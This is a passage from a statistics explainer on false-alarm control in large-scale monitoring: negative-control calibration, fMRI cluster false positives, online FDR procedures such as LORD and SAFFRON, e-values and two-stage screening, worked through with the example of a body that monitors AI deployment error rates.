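The second approach suits the monitoring body better, because a wandering error rate adds the same amount of noise however many answers the reviewers grade. With a τ of 0.09 percentage points, the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.17 for 10,000 answers and from 0.014 to about 0.09 for a million.

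Widening the limits also changes what is tested, from whether a hospital differs from the target to whether it differs by more than hospitals commonly do. If most hospitals had the same serious fault, their results would fall within the wider limits.

### Negative controls

Efron and Spiegelhalter both estimate the noise from the comparisons they want to test, some of which may involve real effects. A negative control avoids mixing real effects into the estimate by using a comparison in which the investigator already knows there is no effect. Any apparent effect must then come from chance or a flaw in the method.

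Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, applied this to drug safety. They began by repeating two published studies with American medical databases covering 4.6 million and 11.2 million people. The first study compared acute liver injury in patients who took isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and in tuberculosis patients who took other drugs. The second concerned antidepressants and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and Schuemie and colleagues tested one of these drugs, sertraline. That study had used a case-control design, which compares the past prescriptions of people who bled with those of similar people who did not, and a self-controlled design, which compares periods when a person was taking the drug with the same person's other periods.

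They then ran the same designs on drugs that, as far as anyone knows, do not cause the outcome. A drug qualified only if its label did not mention the outcome and neither a reference book on drug-induced diseases nor any study linked the two. If the p-values were right, about 5% of these drugs should have shown a significant effect at the 5% level.

| Design | Negative controls significant before calibration | After calibration |
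|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid study, comparison of patient groups | 17 of 34 (50%) | 2 of 34 |
| Sertraline study, case-control | 33 of 46 (72%) | 5 of 46 |
| Sertraline study, self-controlled | 33 of 46 (72%) | 3 of 46 |

Calibration works like Spiegelhalter's second approach, except that the negative controls supply the extra variance and also an average bias. If y is the logarithm of the estimated risk ratio and s its standard error, the calibrated deviation is

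(y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bias among the negative controls. In the case-control design, μ was 0.90, so a harmless drug appeared on average to make bleeding about 2.5 times as likely. Sertraline's estimate was 2.2. Its p-value had been below 0.001, but after calibration it was 0.71. The isoniazid result survived, with a p-value of 0.01.

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how many published findings would remain significant after allowing for bias. They found 4,970 articles on observational studies that gave an effect estimate in the abstract, and 82% of these estimates were statistically significant. If the typical study's bias averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, only 38% of the estimates remain significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings would be lost. With a larger bias that they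 still consider realistic, only 14% of the estimates remain significant.

The negative controls are stronger evidence than the 54% estimate, because Schuemie and colleagues measured the bias in the three designs but assumed that the published literature has the same bias. They also warn that every database needs its own calibration. A finding that loses statistical significance after calibration may still be true. Sertraline might cause bleeding, but these designs could not distinguish it from drugs that don't.

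### Bias compared with repeated testing

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a surveillance system's false alarms come from bias. The study took 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe, and tested the available data each month for nine months. One method, which compared outcomes after vaccination with the previous season's rates, raised a false alarm for 28% of the outcomes. Correcting only for the repeated tests reduced this to 18.3%, correcting only for bias to 10.8%, and correcting for both to 5.4%.

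A self-controlled design on the same data had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% without any correction. Changing the design reduced false alarms about as much as both corrections did, without adding uncertainty to the estimates. But self-controlled designs do not always perform this well, as the sertraline study shows, and researchers could not have told which designs did without the negative controls.

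### What calibration assumes

Calibration misses some real effects for the same reason that Efron's wider curve does. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (2022) evaluated many designs and found that restoring the 5% false-alarm rate typically increased the number of missed effects.

It also assumes that the controls have the same range of biases as the comparison of interest. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative controls and how to use them* that nobody can verify this. In a review they cite, only 4.3% of 184 papers that used negative controls explained why the controls should share the bias. Controls can also appear unbiased because two biases cancel, or because there are too few data to reveal one.

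The monitoring body could make its own negative controls by storing a few thousand old answers and slipping them into each month's grading. The answers never change, so any rise in their measured error rate must come from the reviewers. The body could subtract that rise from every deployment's error rate, which would also let it detect a small real shift across all 1,000 deployments. To detect a change in what customers ask, which stored answers would not reveal, the body would need controls that depend on the customers but not on the AI system, such as the length of their questions.

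### Brain scans of people at rest

Brain imaging provides a much larger test on data with no real effect. A scanner divides the brain into a grid of small cubes called voxels, and researchers compare each voxel's activity during a task with its activity at rest. Many researchers mark every voxel that passes a first threshold, then calculate whether a cluster of adjoining marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. The calculation depends on how strongly the noise in nearby voxels is correlated.

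In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three most common fMRI software packages on data from 499 healthy people scanned at rest. They invented task timings, drew random groups of people, and ran about 3 million group analyses. Nobody had performed a task, so every significant cluster was false. The packages were supposed to keep the chance of finding at least one false cluster at 5%, but in some settings it reached 70%.

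The software assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance like a bell curve. The real correlation extended further, so large clusters of noise were more common than this assumption implied. A first threshold of p = 0.01 produced far more false positives than one of 0.001. The false positive rate stayed within 5% for tests of single voxels, which don't depend on cluster size, and in most cases for a method that repeatedly shuffles the data and so takes the correlation from the scans themselves. One package also had a programming error that had gone unnoticed for 15 years, but all three packages produced too many false positives.

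Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results called into question some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole literature of the method, and newspapers repeated the figure. They soon published a correction that replaced it with "a number of" studies but did not change the measured false-positive rates. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster tests with the lenient first threshold. Strong results in those papers could easily survive a correct analysis.

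### Why a stricter threshold does not remove bias

A stricter threshold does little to protect against bias when there are plenty of data. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625 for eight diseases. It also tested 22 negative controls, of which about 0.14 would be expected to pass that threshold by chance, but ten did. The typical bias was only about 6%, but the study was large enough for 6% to look highly significant. After calibration, none of the controls and none of the eight diseases passed.

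Particle physics has a similar case. LHCb, another detector at the LHC, measures R(K), the ratio of how often a B meson decays into a kaon and two muons to how often it decays into a kaon and two electrons. The standard theory predicts a ratio very close to 1. In 2021 the collaboration reported about 0.85, which was 3.1 sigma below the prediction. Lyons reports that a new analysis in December 2022 was much more consistent with the theory, and that an overlooked background had apparently affected the original result. When the detector mistakes other particles for electrons, the electron count rises and the ratio falls.

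The 5-sigma rule prevented a false discovery here, since LHCb had claimed only "evidence". But an overlooked background grows with the data. If the whole deviation had come from this background and the uncertainty had shrunk in the usual way, about 2.6 times as much data would have raised its significance from 3.1 sigma to 5. Repeating the experiment, Rosenfeld's remedy for flukes, would have reproduced the error if the physicists had analysed the new data the same way. They corrected the result by studying more closely which particles the detector had misidentified.

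The monitoring body could make the same mistake when it replaces its reviewers. Suppose the new ones mark 2.1% of answers as errors where the old ones would have marked 2%. The difference is 0.7 sigma with 10,000 graded answers, which nobody would notice, but 7 sigma with a million, and the body would then confidently but wrongly tell the operator that the deployment had got worse. Regrading the stored answers would expose the mistake, because the new reviewers would mark those more harshly too.

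## Searches that never end: controlling false alarms over time

All the procedures so far need a complete list of p-values, but the monitoring body never has one, because each month brings another 100,000 comparisons. Each month also adds evidence about questions that stay open, such as whether a deployment has got worse since its launch. Error budgets can handle the new comparisons, while e-values are better for the open questions.

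### Why monthly lists do not add up

Suppose the operator of one deployment applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to its 100 measures each month. Once a year, one measure shifts for a month by enough to guarantee an alarm. Every alarm in the other 11 months is false. If the comparisons are independent, there will be about 0.12 false alarms in each quiet month and 0.23 in the month with the shift. That makes about 1.6 false alarms a year and one true one, so over many years about 61% of the operator's alarms will be false, even though the FDR never exceeds 10% in any month. The monthly FDR is much lower because it averages in the many months without alarms as zeros, and those months don't affect the share of false alarms among those the operator has to investigate.

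The monitoring body in the running example has less of a problem because it gets about 63 alarms every month. If all months are alike, about 10% of the alarms over the whole run will also be false. But if a few months produce thousands of false alarms, as happened when all comparisons shared a fluctuation, most of the alarms in a decade can be false while the FDR stays low.

The operator could instead rerun Benjamini-Hochberg on every p-value since monitoring began, but the limits would then keep changing. A lone p-value of 0.0008 is flagged among 100 comparisons, where its limit is 0.001, but not among 200, where its limit is 0.0005, and by then someone has already investigated it. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, point out that the procedure needs the entire series, whereas a monitoring system has to decide about each observation as it arrives.

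### Spending and earning

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a budget for false alarms. Each alarm adds to the budget, and each comparison that raises no alarm reduces it by a/(1 − a), where a is the comparison's p-value threshold. A null comparison raises no alarm with probability 1 − a, so its average deduction is a, which is also the average number of false alarms it causes.

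In the next table, the budget starts at 0.10, each alarm adds 0.10, and each comparison risks a tenth of whatever is left.

| Comparison | Budget before | Threshold | p-value | Alarm | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0099 | 0.31 | no | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.0089 | 0.0004 | yes | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.0186 | 0.015 | yes | 0.290 |
| 4 | 0.290 | 0.0282 | 0.62 | no | 0.261 |
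| 5 | 0.261 | 0.0254 | 0.09 | no | 0.235 |

The third comparison raises an alarm only because the second did. With the first comparison's threshold, its p-value of 0.015 would not have passed.

If no more alarms follow, the budget shrinks by a tenth with each comparison. After 50 more comparisons the threshold is about 0.00012, and after 100 it is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.8 sigma. In the running example, a real shift occurs only once in 1,000 comparisons on average, and by then the threshold would be so low that no realistic shift could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

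Risking a thousandth of the budget on each comparison would work much better in the running example. The average threshold would settle near 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for Benjamini-Hochberg, because in the long run the body can spend only the 0.10 that each alarm brings in. But 10,000 comparisons without an alarm, about three days' worth, would still reduce the budget by a factor of 22,000.

Foster and Stine's method limits mFDR, the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of alarms. (With the starting budget in the table, the exact guarantee adds one to the number of alarms.) According to *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), mFDR and FDR can be very different when results vary a lot. For the operator with one real shift a year, the monthly FDR is below 10%, but the ratio of the two averages is 61%. The ratio is closer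 to the share of false alarms that someone will see when working through the alarms year after year.

### LORD and SAFFRON

LORD, a procedure by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, limits the FDR itself at every point in the sequence. It keeps

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none) ≤ α

The sum of the thresholds is at least the average number of false alarms, so this is the estimate behind Benjamini-Hochberg, updated after every comparison. The proof requires that the p-values are independent and that an extra alarm never lowers a later threshold. *SAFFRON* (2018) explains that Foster and Stine's original way of setting thresholds does not guarantee the second condition, so their proof covers only mFDR.

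One way to meet LORD's condition is to divide each allowance over future comparisons on a fixed schedule. Suppose α is 0.10 and the tth comparison after an allowance arrives gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of it. The fractions are then a half, a sixth, a twelfth, and so on, and they add up to 1. The starting allowance is 0.05, the first alarm adds another 0.05, and each later alarm adds 0.10.

The first threshold is then 0.025, and without alarms the tenth is 0.00045. If the tenth comparison raises an alarm, the next threshold rises to 0.0254, and if that comparison also raises an alarm, the one after it is 0.059. Over a long run without alarms, the thresholds approach zero again, though more slowly than when each comparison risks a tenth of the budget. If there are never any alarms, the thousandth comparison has a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 5.3 sigma.

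SAFFRON is meant to stretch the budget by deducting only for comparisons that look null. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, it deducts twice a comparison's threshold if the p-value is above the cutoff, and nothing otherwise. Half of all null p-values are above 0.5, so a null comparison still uses its full threshold on average, while most real shifts use nothing. This method applies Storey's estimate of the null share to a sequence. It saves almost nothing when 999 comparisons in 1,000 are null. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) report in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that SAFFRON typically improves on LORD only when more than half of the comparisons involve real effects.

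### Budgets that forget

Rebjock and colleagues wanted to keep detecting anomalies that make up less than 1% of a series. They start from an earlier idea, an FDR with a decaying memory. After each new comparison, the weight of every past alarm is multiplied by δ, a number slightly below 1. With δ = 0.99, an alarm 100 comparisons ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. They then show that the threshold need never fall below

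α × η × (1 − δ)

where η is a constant added to the number of alarms to keep the ratio stable. With α at 10%, η at 1 and δ at 0.99, the minimum is 0.001, however long ago the last alarm was.

They set a target of 10% and varied the share of anomalous points from 0.01% to 90%, simulating 100 series of 20,000 points for each share. As this share fell, ordinary LORD and SAFFRON soon found almost no anomalies. The versions with a memory of δ = 0.99 still found a substantial fraction and kept the decaying FDR within its limit, but a growing proportion of all their alarms was false.

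A minimum threshold makes this unavoidable. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 is a real anomaly. A threshold of 0.001 gives about one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons and at most one real alarm, so at least half of the alarms are false. The decaying FDR can still be below 10% because most of the time there has been no recent alarm, and the share of false alarms then counts as roughly zero. The operator's monthly lists had the same flaw.

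The body could choose a longer memory, such as δ = 0.99999, which covers roughly a month of 100,000 comparisons. The minimum threshold is then 10⁻⁶, the same as the Bonferroni threshold at 10% for one month's comparisons, so even after a long quiet period the body's threshold would be no stricter than if it applied Bonferroni each month.

Rebjock and colleagues also used the Server Machine Dataset, which contains many measurements from computer servers, with 4.16% of the time points labelled as anomalous. They calculated each p-value from the mean and standard deviation of recent points, then took the smallest across all measurements at each time point. Neither version of LORD or SAFFRON kept the ordinary FDR very close to its target. Taking the smallest p-value without correction probably contributed, since it produces p-values that are too small when nothing is wrong. The decaying FDR was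 much closer to its target, and the versions with memory decay found more anomalies for the same realised share of false alarms.

A fixed threshold achieved about the same trade-off between false alarms and detections in their simulations, but the adaptive rules let the user set a target beforehand, without labelled examples of anomalies. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated sensor network. A fixed threshold detected more anomalies but exceeded the FDR limit when anomalies were rare, while a threshold that depended on past alarms stayed within the limit.

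Correlation between months is a further problem. A correction like Benjamini and Yekutieli's would divide each threshold by a sum that grows with the number of comparisons, so the thresholds would eventually become too strict to be useful. Rebjock and colleagues instead assume that each p-value depends only on the last L, and they delay the reward for an alarm by L comparisons. This limits mFDR, but it would not help with a team of reviewers whose strictness affects every deployment for years.

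### A stricter level for each window

Krönert and colleagues return to Benjamini-Hochberg but apply it to a sliding window of the m most recent p-values. In a long series, the overall share of false alarms approaches the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of alarms. They therefore limit that ratio in each window, which means using a stricter level than α. If the anomalies are strong enough to detect and make up a share π of the series, the level is approximately

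α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(mπ))

Here mπ is the average number of anomalies in a window. For the operator with 100 measures a month and one shift a year, it is 1/12, so α′ is 0.85% instead of 10%. The same calculation then gives 0.11 false alarms a year instead of 1.6, and about 10% of all alarms are false, but a lone alarm has to reach 3.8 sigma instead of 3.1. For the monitoring body, mπ is 100 and α′ is 9.9%, so monthly Benjamini-Hochberg needs almost no adjustment.

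π is usually unknown, but the body could estimate a suitable level from past data. The proofs also assume that observations are independent and that each anomaly lasts only one observation. An error rate that rises and stays high would fit these assumptions poorly.

The method compares each observation with n past normal ones and uses the share that were at least as extreme as its p-value. The false alarm rate depends on n. Suppose an alarm requires a p-value of 0.001 or less. With 999 past values, the new one must be more extreme than all of them, which happens by chance once in 1,000 times. With 1,000 past values, it can also be the second most extreme, because 1/1,000 still passes, so the chance of a false alarm nearly doubles. In a simulation with 100 observations, one of them anomalous, Krönert and colleagues found that the FDR repeatedly jumped above its target as n grew, with each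 jump smaller than the last. They recommend setting n to one less than a multiple of m/α′. The monitoring body would need about a million past normal values, so it would have to pool deployments with similar noise.

### Looking again at the same question

The body may also want to test whether a deployment's error rate has been above 2% since launch, using all the answers graded so far. Repeating this test as more answers are graded raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem Grosso and colleagues call the "look-elsewhen" effect. Under a two-sided 5% rule, the chance rises from 5% with one look to about 19% with ten equally spaced looks and about 37% with 100, and a false alarm is certain if the looks never end.

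Repeatedly checking data as they accumulate has little effect on the false alarm rate at a 5 sigma threshold. The largest deviation in n accumulating observations grows only like √(2 ln ln n), and internal studies at CDF and CMS found a modest effect. Clinical trials, which use much weaker thresholds, usually plan a few interim analyses and divide the permitted error probability among them. A monitoring body would have to divide it among an unlimited number of analyses.

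E-values avoid this. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The simplest example is a likelihood ratio. If the customer-service deployment makes 230 errors in 10,000 answers, that count is 8.9 times as probable at an error rate of 2.3% as at 2%, so the e-value is 8.9. A month with 200 errors gives an e-value of 0.12.

The e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Each month's data multiply the stake. Two months with 230 errors each would turn it into 80. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The body can therefore look every month and stop whenever it likes.

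This freedom reduces power. In a single month, an e-value of 20 requires 236 errors, while the ordinary 5% rule requires 223. If the true rate is 2.3%, the higher threshold lowers the power from 68% to about 35%. To allow for 100,000 comparisons as Bonferroni does, the e-process would have to reach 2 million, which would typically take seven months. In a single test on a date fixed in advance, an average excess would reach the Bonferroni threshold with just over five months of data.

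Monitoring also differs from a trial because the shift may begin after years without one. Twelve average months with no change would shrink the gambler's money to about 10⁻¹¹. If the error rate then rose to 2.3%, it would take nearly a year of betting just to bring the money back to 1. The body can avoid this delay by dividing the initial stake among many starting months, since a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process. If month s gets 1/(s(s + 1)) of the stake, the bets on a rise that begins in month 13 start with 1/182 of the money, and detecting that rise takes about two months longer than detecting one that begins in month 1.

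Grosso and colleagues describe the same approach for anomalies whose location is unknown. A weighted average of many e-values is itself an e-value if the analyst chooses the weights before seeing the data, but the largest of them is not. The weights already account for the search, so no trial factor is necessary afterwards. Grosso and colleagues see little reason to use e-values when physicists analyse a fixed dataset and can simulate the background. They also warn that a likelihood ratio may not be an e-value when the null hypothesis includes systematic uncertainties. If a deployment's normal error rate varies around 2%, a ratio calculated for exactly 2% has this problem, and the resulting inaccuracy compounds every month.

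### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα). It then raises alarms for the top k. With ten comparisons and α at 10%, a single alarm requires an e-value of at least 100, while five alarms require the fifth largest to be at least 20.

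The procedure keeps the FDR at or below α whatever the dependence between comparisons. If there are R alarms, each has an e-value of at least m/(Rα). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the share of alarms that are false, and 1/R is at most α/m times that alarm's e-value. A null e-value averages at most 1, so each null comparison adds at most α/m to this share on average. There are at most m null comparisons, so the FDR is at most α. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof needs only the sum of the null e-values to average at most m, so some of them can average more than 1 if others average less.

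*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) says that in practice the FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, which reduces its power and greatly limits its use. To see how large the loss of power can be in the running example, suppose the body calculates likelihood ratios for a shift of 4 standard errors, the true size.

| Procedure at 10% | Real shifts found of 100 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
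| Benjamini-Hochberg | 57 | independence or positive dependence |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 28 | any dependence |
| e-BH | 26 | any dependence |
| Bonferroni | 23 | any dependence, and limits the chance of any false alarm |

Fewer than 1% of the e-BH alarms would be false. If the body calculated the ratios for shifts of 3 standard errors instead, it would find only about 8 of the 100. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that any procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH with suitable e-values, so the loss comes from the choice of e-values, not from the procedure.

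e-BH is more useful to the monitoring body for questions that stay open than for a single month's list, where it has little to offer. The body can keep an e-process for each open question and apply e-BH to the current values. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) develops this combination. Each e-process must remain a fair bet given everything the body has seen, including in the other comparisons. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) addresses the case where new questions keep arriving while evidence on each one is still accumulating.

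### False alarms per year

Gravitational-wave observatories report a false-alarm rate with their public alerts instead of limiting the share of alerts that are false. A rate of one a year means noise alone would produce a candidate at least that strong about once a year. Rosenfeld's estimate of one 5-sigma fluke every 35 years was also a false-alarm rate.

The monitoring body makes 1.2 million comparisons a year, so a limit of one false alarm a year means a p-value threshold of 1 in 1.2 million. The table shows three such limits, with either one or 100 real shifts of 4 standard errors a month.

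| False alarms allowed | Threshold in sigma | Share of real shifts found | False share, 100 real shifts a month | False share, 1 real shift a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 4.8 | 21% | 0.4% | 28% |
| One a week | 3.9 | 53% | 8% | 89% |
| One a day | 3.4 | 72% | 30% | 98% |

A rate limit fixes the number of false alarms, so the share of alarms that are false depends on how many real shifts occur. An FDR limit fixes the average share instead, by letting the threshold vary. It is better when real shifts are common and investigators work through a long list, because the threshold relaxes when there are more real shifts to find.

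A rate limit is better when real events are rare and people respond to each alarm separately. The threshold stays the same after a quiet decade, so alpha-death cannot occur. The body can easily check the rate against the stored answers it regrades as negative controls, and can convert it directly into staff time. Krönert and colleagues mention alarm fatigue, in which too many alarms lead staff to ignore some or respond late. A body with few real shifts could have this problem if its rate limit allowed one false alarm a day, since 98% of its alarms would be false.

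The body can also publish, with every alarm, how often chance would produce a deviation that large, and let recipients set their own limits. Across all 100,000 monthly comparisons, chance would produce a deviation of 4.3 sigma, such as 260 errors where 200 were expected, about 11 times a year. An operator that checks only its own 100 measures would see one by chance about every 90 years, so the body should state which comparisons each published rate covers.

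## Screening first and confirming on new data

The monitoring body can treat an alarm as a reason to collect more data on that one comparison, and then use the new data to judge whether the shift is real. Grosso and colleagues recommend the same approach for anomaly detectors in physics. With very little extra data, a lenient search followed by a strict test on the new data finds far more real shifts than a single strict threshold.

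### A 3-sigma screen and a retest

With 100 real shifts of 4 standard errors, a 3-sigma rule flags about 219 of the month's 100,000 comparisons, 84 of them real. Suppose the reviewers then grade a fresh sample for each of these 219, as large as the first. Bonferroni at 5% now corrects for only 219 comparisons, so the p-value threshold is 0.05/219, or 3.5 sigma, instead of the 4.89 sigma needed for all 100,000. Each real shift has a 69% chance of passing, so the retest confirms about 58 of the 84, along with about 0.03 of the 135 false candidates on average. Applying Bonferroni to all 100,000 comparisons in a single stage would find only about 19 of the 100 real shifts.

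The retest adds only 0.2% to the month's grading. Spreading the same effort over all 100,000 comparisons would add about 22 answers to each one's 10,000, too few to make a difference.

The best threshold for the screen depends on how large a fresh sample the body can afford for each candidate.

| Screen | Candidates | Real shifts among them | Confirmed with an equal fresh sample | Confirmed with a sample four times as large | Extra data, equal / fourfold |
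|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 2,370 | 98 | 45 | 98 | 2.4% / 9.5% |
| 2.5 sigma | 714 | 93 | 54 | 93 | 0.7% / 2.9% |
| 3 sigma | 219 | 84 | 58 | 84 | 0.2% / 0.9% |
| 3.5 sigma | 92 | 69 | 53 | 69 | 0.1% / 0.4% |

A 2-sigma screen does worse than a 3-sigma screen when the samples are equal, because its longer list of candidates makes the second threshold stricter. With larger samples, the second threshold hardly matters, and the number of shifts the body finds depends mainly on the screen.

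A body that can tolerate a few false confirmations could instead apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to the retest. This would confirm about 83 of the 84 real candidates, along with five false ones. Used in a single stage, the same procedure finds 57 real shifts and raises six false alarms.

The retest cannot recover anything the screen missed. If the shifts were 2 standard errors, only 16 would pass a 3-sigma screen, and a retest of the same size would confirm about one of them.

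The body does not always have to wait for fresh data. If a deployment answers a million questions a month and 10,000 of the answers have been graded, the body can draw a second sample from the other 990,000. Complaint counts leave no unused data to sample, so the body would have to wait for next month's complaints, and a shift that had ended by then would look like a false alarm.

### Reusing the first sample

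This calculation requires a fresh sample. Suppose the body applied the 3.5-sigma threshold to the 219 candidates' original deviations instead. Those deviations all exceed 3 sigma already, so a null candidate would have a 17% chance of passing rather than 0.02%. The body would accept about 69 real shifts and 23 false ones, while claiming a 5% chance of any false confirmation.

A milder version of the mistake, and an easier one to make, is to add the new answers to the old ones and test the total, on the grounds that more data are better. With the threshold for 219 comparisons, this gives about seven false confirmations instead of 0.03.

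Splitting the existing data into two halves avoids the bias but loses power. With 5,000 answers for the screen and 5,000 for the retest, a shift of 4 standard errors in the full data becomes 2.8 in each half. The two stages then find about 12 real shifts, compared with 19 for a single strict test on all 10,000 answers. Two stages help only when the body can choose where to collect additional data.

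Geneticists have long worked this way, because measuring a million variants in every participant was expensive. According to *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs*, measuring only the promising variants in the second group can cut the total cost, even if each of those measurements costs much more.

Many genetic studies reuse the first sample, but with a threshold that accounts for the reuse. Pan, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*, note that considering each stage separately often wastes information. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes combining both samples for the candidates, then correcting for the original number of tests (3,205 genes in that study) instead of the number of candidates.

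For the monitoring body, that means averaging the two samples and requiring 4.89 sigma. This would find about 72 of the 100 real shifts, compared with 58 from the retest alone. Doubling the data for all 100,000 comparisons would find only six more. *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* found the same advantage in simulated data with 9,187 variants. The combined test detected more variants near the relevant genes, even though its threshold was slightly higher.

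If the first sample was misleading because a strict reviewer graded it, the combined test carries that error into the total. A retest graded by a different reviewer and analyzed separately would expose the error.

A single dataset can also be used for both screening and confirmation if it contains two independent kinds of information. *Joint Analysis for Genome-Wide Association Studies in Family-Based Designs* (Sha, Zhang and Zhang, 2011) describes a method that selects variants by comparing families, then tests them by comparing relatives within each family.

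### The winner's curse

A shift that has just passed a strict threshold usually looks larger than it is. If the true shift is 4 standard errors, measurements scatter around 4, but only those above 4.89 pass Bonferroni, and these average about 5.4. In the customer-service deployment, this would mean a true error rate of 2.56% and an average measured rate of about 2.76% when an alarm is raised. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize's value the most.

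The winner's curse matters when the body plans a retest. Suppose 19 comparisons pass the screen, and the body wants a 90% chance of confirming each one. If it takes the estimated shift of 5.4 standard errors at face value, it will grade about 5,600 new answers per comparison. If the true shift is 4 standard errors, that sample gives only a 58% chance of confirmation, and the body will wrongly conclude that many of its alarms were flukes. A 90% chance requires about 10,400 answers per comparison.

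The exaggeration is worst for weak shifts. A true shift of 4 standard errors that passes a 3-sigma screen is measured at 4.3 on average, but a true shift of 2 is measured at 3.5. Selecting shifts that pass the retest also exaggerates their size somewhat, since confirmed shifts of 4 average about 4.5 in the retest data. To estimate sizes without bias, the body should record the retest result for every candidate, including those that fail.

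A screen can also make warnings appear to work. The 219 candidates have an average deviation of 3.7 standard errors in the screen and will average 1.5 in the retest, even if no operator does anything. If the body had sent each operator a warning letter before the retest, it might have credited the letters with the drop.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives a real case of the same effect in reverse. From 2004, the English government set each hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) a target for cutting infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The targets started from the trust's count in a single baseline year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases one year and then, apparently by luck, only 23 in its baseline year. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years and missed its target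 each time.

### Weighting the comparisons

An analyst who screens uses data to decide where to look harder, but can also use what was known beforehand. In 2006 Christopher Genovese, Kathryn Roeder and Larry Wasserman showed how to do this with weights. The analyst gives each comparison a weight, so that the weights average 1 over the whole family, then divides each p-value by its weight and applies Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg as usual.

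The guarantees still hold because a null comparison with weight w contributes at most wα/m to the error rate instead of α/m. The weights add up to m, so the total is at most α. The analyst must choose the weights without seeing the p-values.

Suppose operators have just replaced the model behind 50 of the 1,000 deployments, and the body expects many of the month's shifts to be in those 50. It gives the 5,000 comparisons from those deployments a weight of 10, which leaves a weight of 0.53 for each of the others. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 4.89 to 4.4 sigma for the favoured comparisons and rises to 5.0 for the rest. If half of the 100 real shifts are in the favoured group, the body finds about 25 instead of 19. If the shifts are instead spread evenly across all deployments, it finds about 16. A wrong guess loses few detections because a large change in the p-value limit moves the threshold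 only slightly.

The two-stage design can be seen as an extreme form of weighting. The 219 candidates get a weight of about 457 each, and everything else gets zero. The weights are valid because they come from the first sample and the p-values come from the second.

### Testing groups before their members

Another way to order the search is to test groups first. In a procedure that Daniel Yekutieli published in 2008, the hypotheses form a tree. The analyst applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the top level, then separately within each group flagged there. The FDR over the whole tree can be about twice the level used at each step.

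Suppose the 100 real shifts all occur in 10 deployments, with 10 shifted measures in each. The body first adds up the 100 deviations within each deployment. A bad deployment's total is 4 sigma on average, and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% over the 1,000 totals picks out about eight of the ten. The body then tests the measures within each of those eight, correcting for only 100 comparisons at a time. It finds about 77 real shifts, with eight or nine false alarms, compared with 57 real shifts and six false alarms when it tests all 100,000 comparisons together.

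If the same 100 shifts were spread across 100 deployments, one in each, each deployment's total would rise by only 0.4 sigma. The first step would almost never select the deployments with shifts, so the body would find almost none of them.

A tree-based scan statistic tests every level of grouping at once, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Martin Kulldorff's 2003 proposal for monitoring deaths from occupational disease. In drug and vaccine safety, the tree is usually the international classification of diagnoses, which divides 21 broad categories into increasingly specific codes. A side effect that doctors record under five related codes may be too rare to stand out in any one of them but still show up in the branch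 that contains all five.

Yih, Daley and colleagues (2022), in *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, scanned across time as well. They followed vaccinated people for 56 days and tested every window from 2 to 28 days long, or 1,134 windows for each diagnosis or group. The design was self-controlled, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If the vaccine has no effect, cases should be spread evenly over time. Simulated datasets give a global p-value for the whole scan, as in a physicist's search. They also left out the broadest and most specific levels of the tree to preserve statistical power.

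### Sixty thousand possible side effects

*Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) applied the method to more than 60,000 possible adverse events after 1.3 million doses of an updated booster. The threshold was a p-value of 0.01. Moderna's vaccine produced no clusters. Pfizer-BioNTech's produced clusters of four kinds:

| Cluster | Days after vaccination | Likely explanation |
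|---|---|---|
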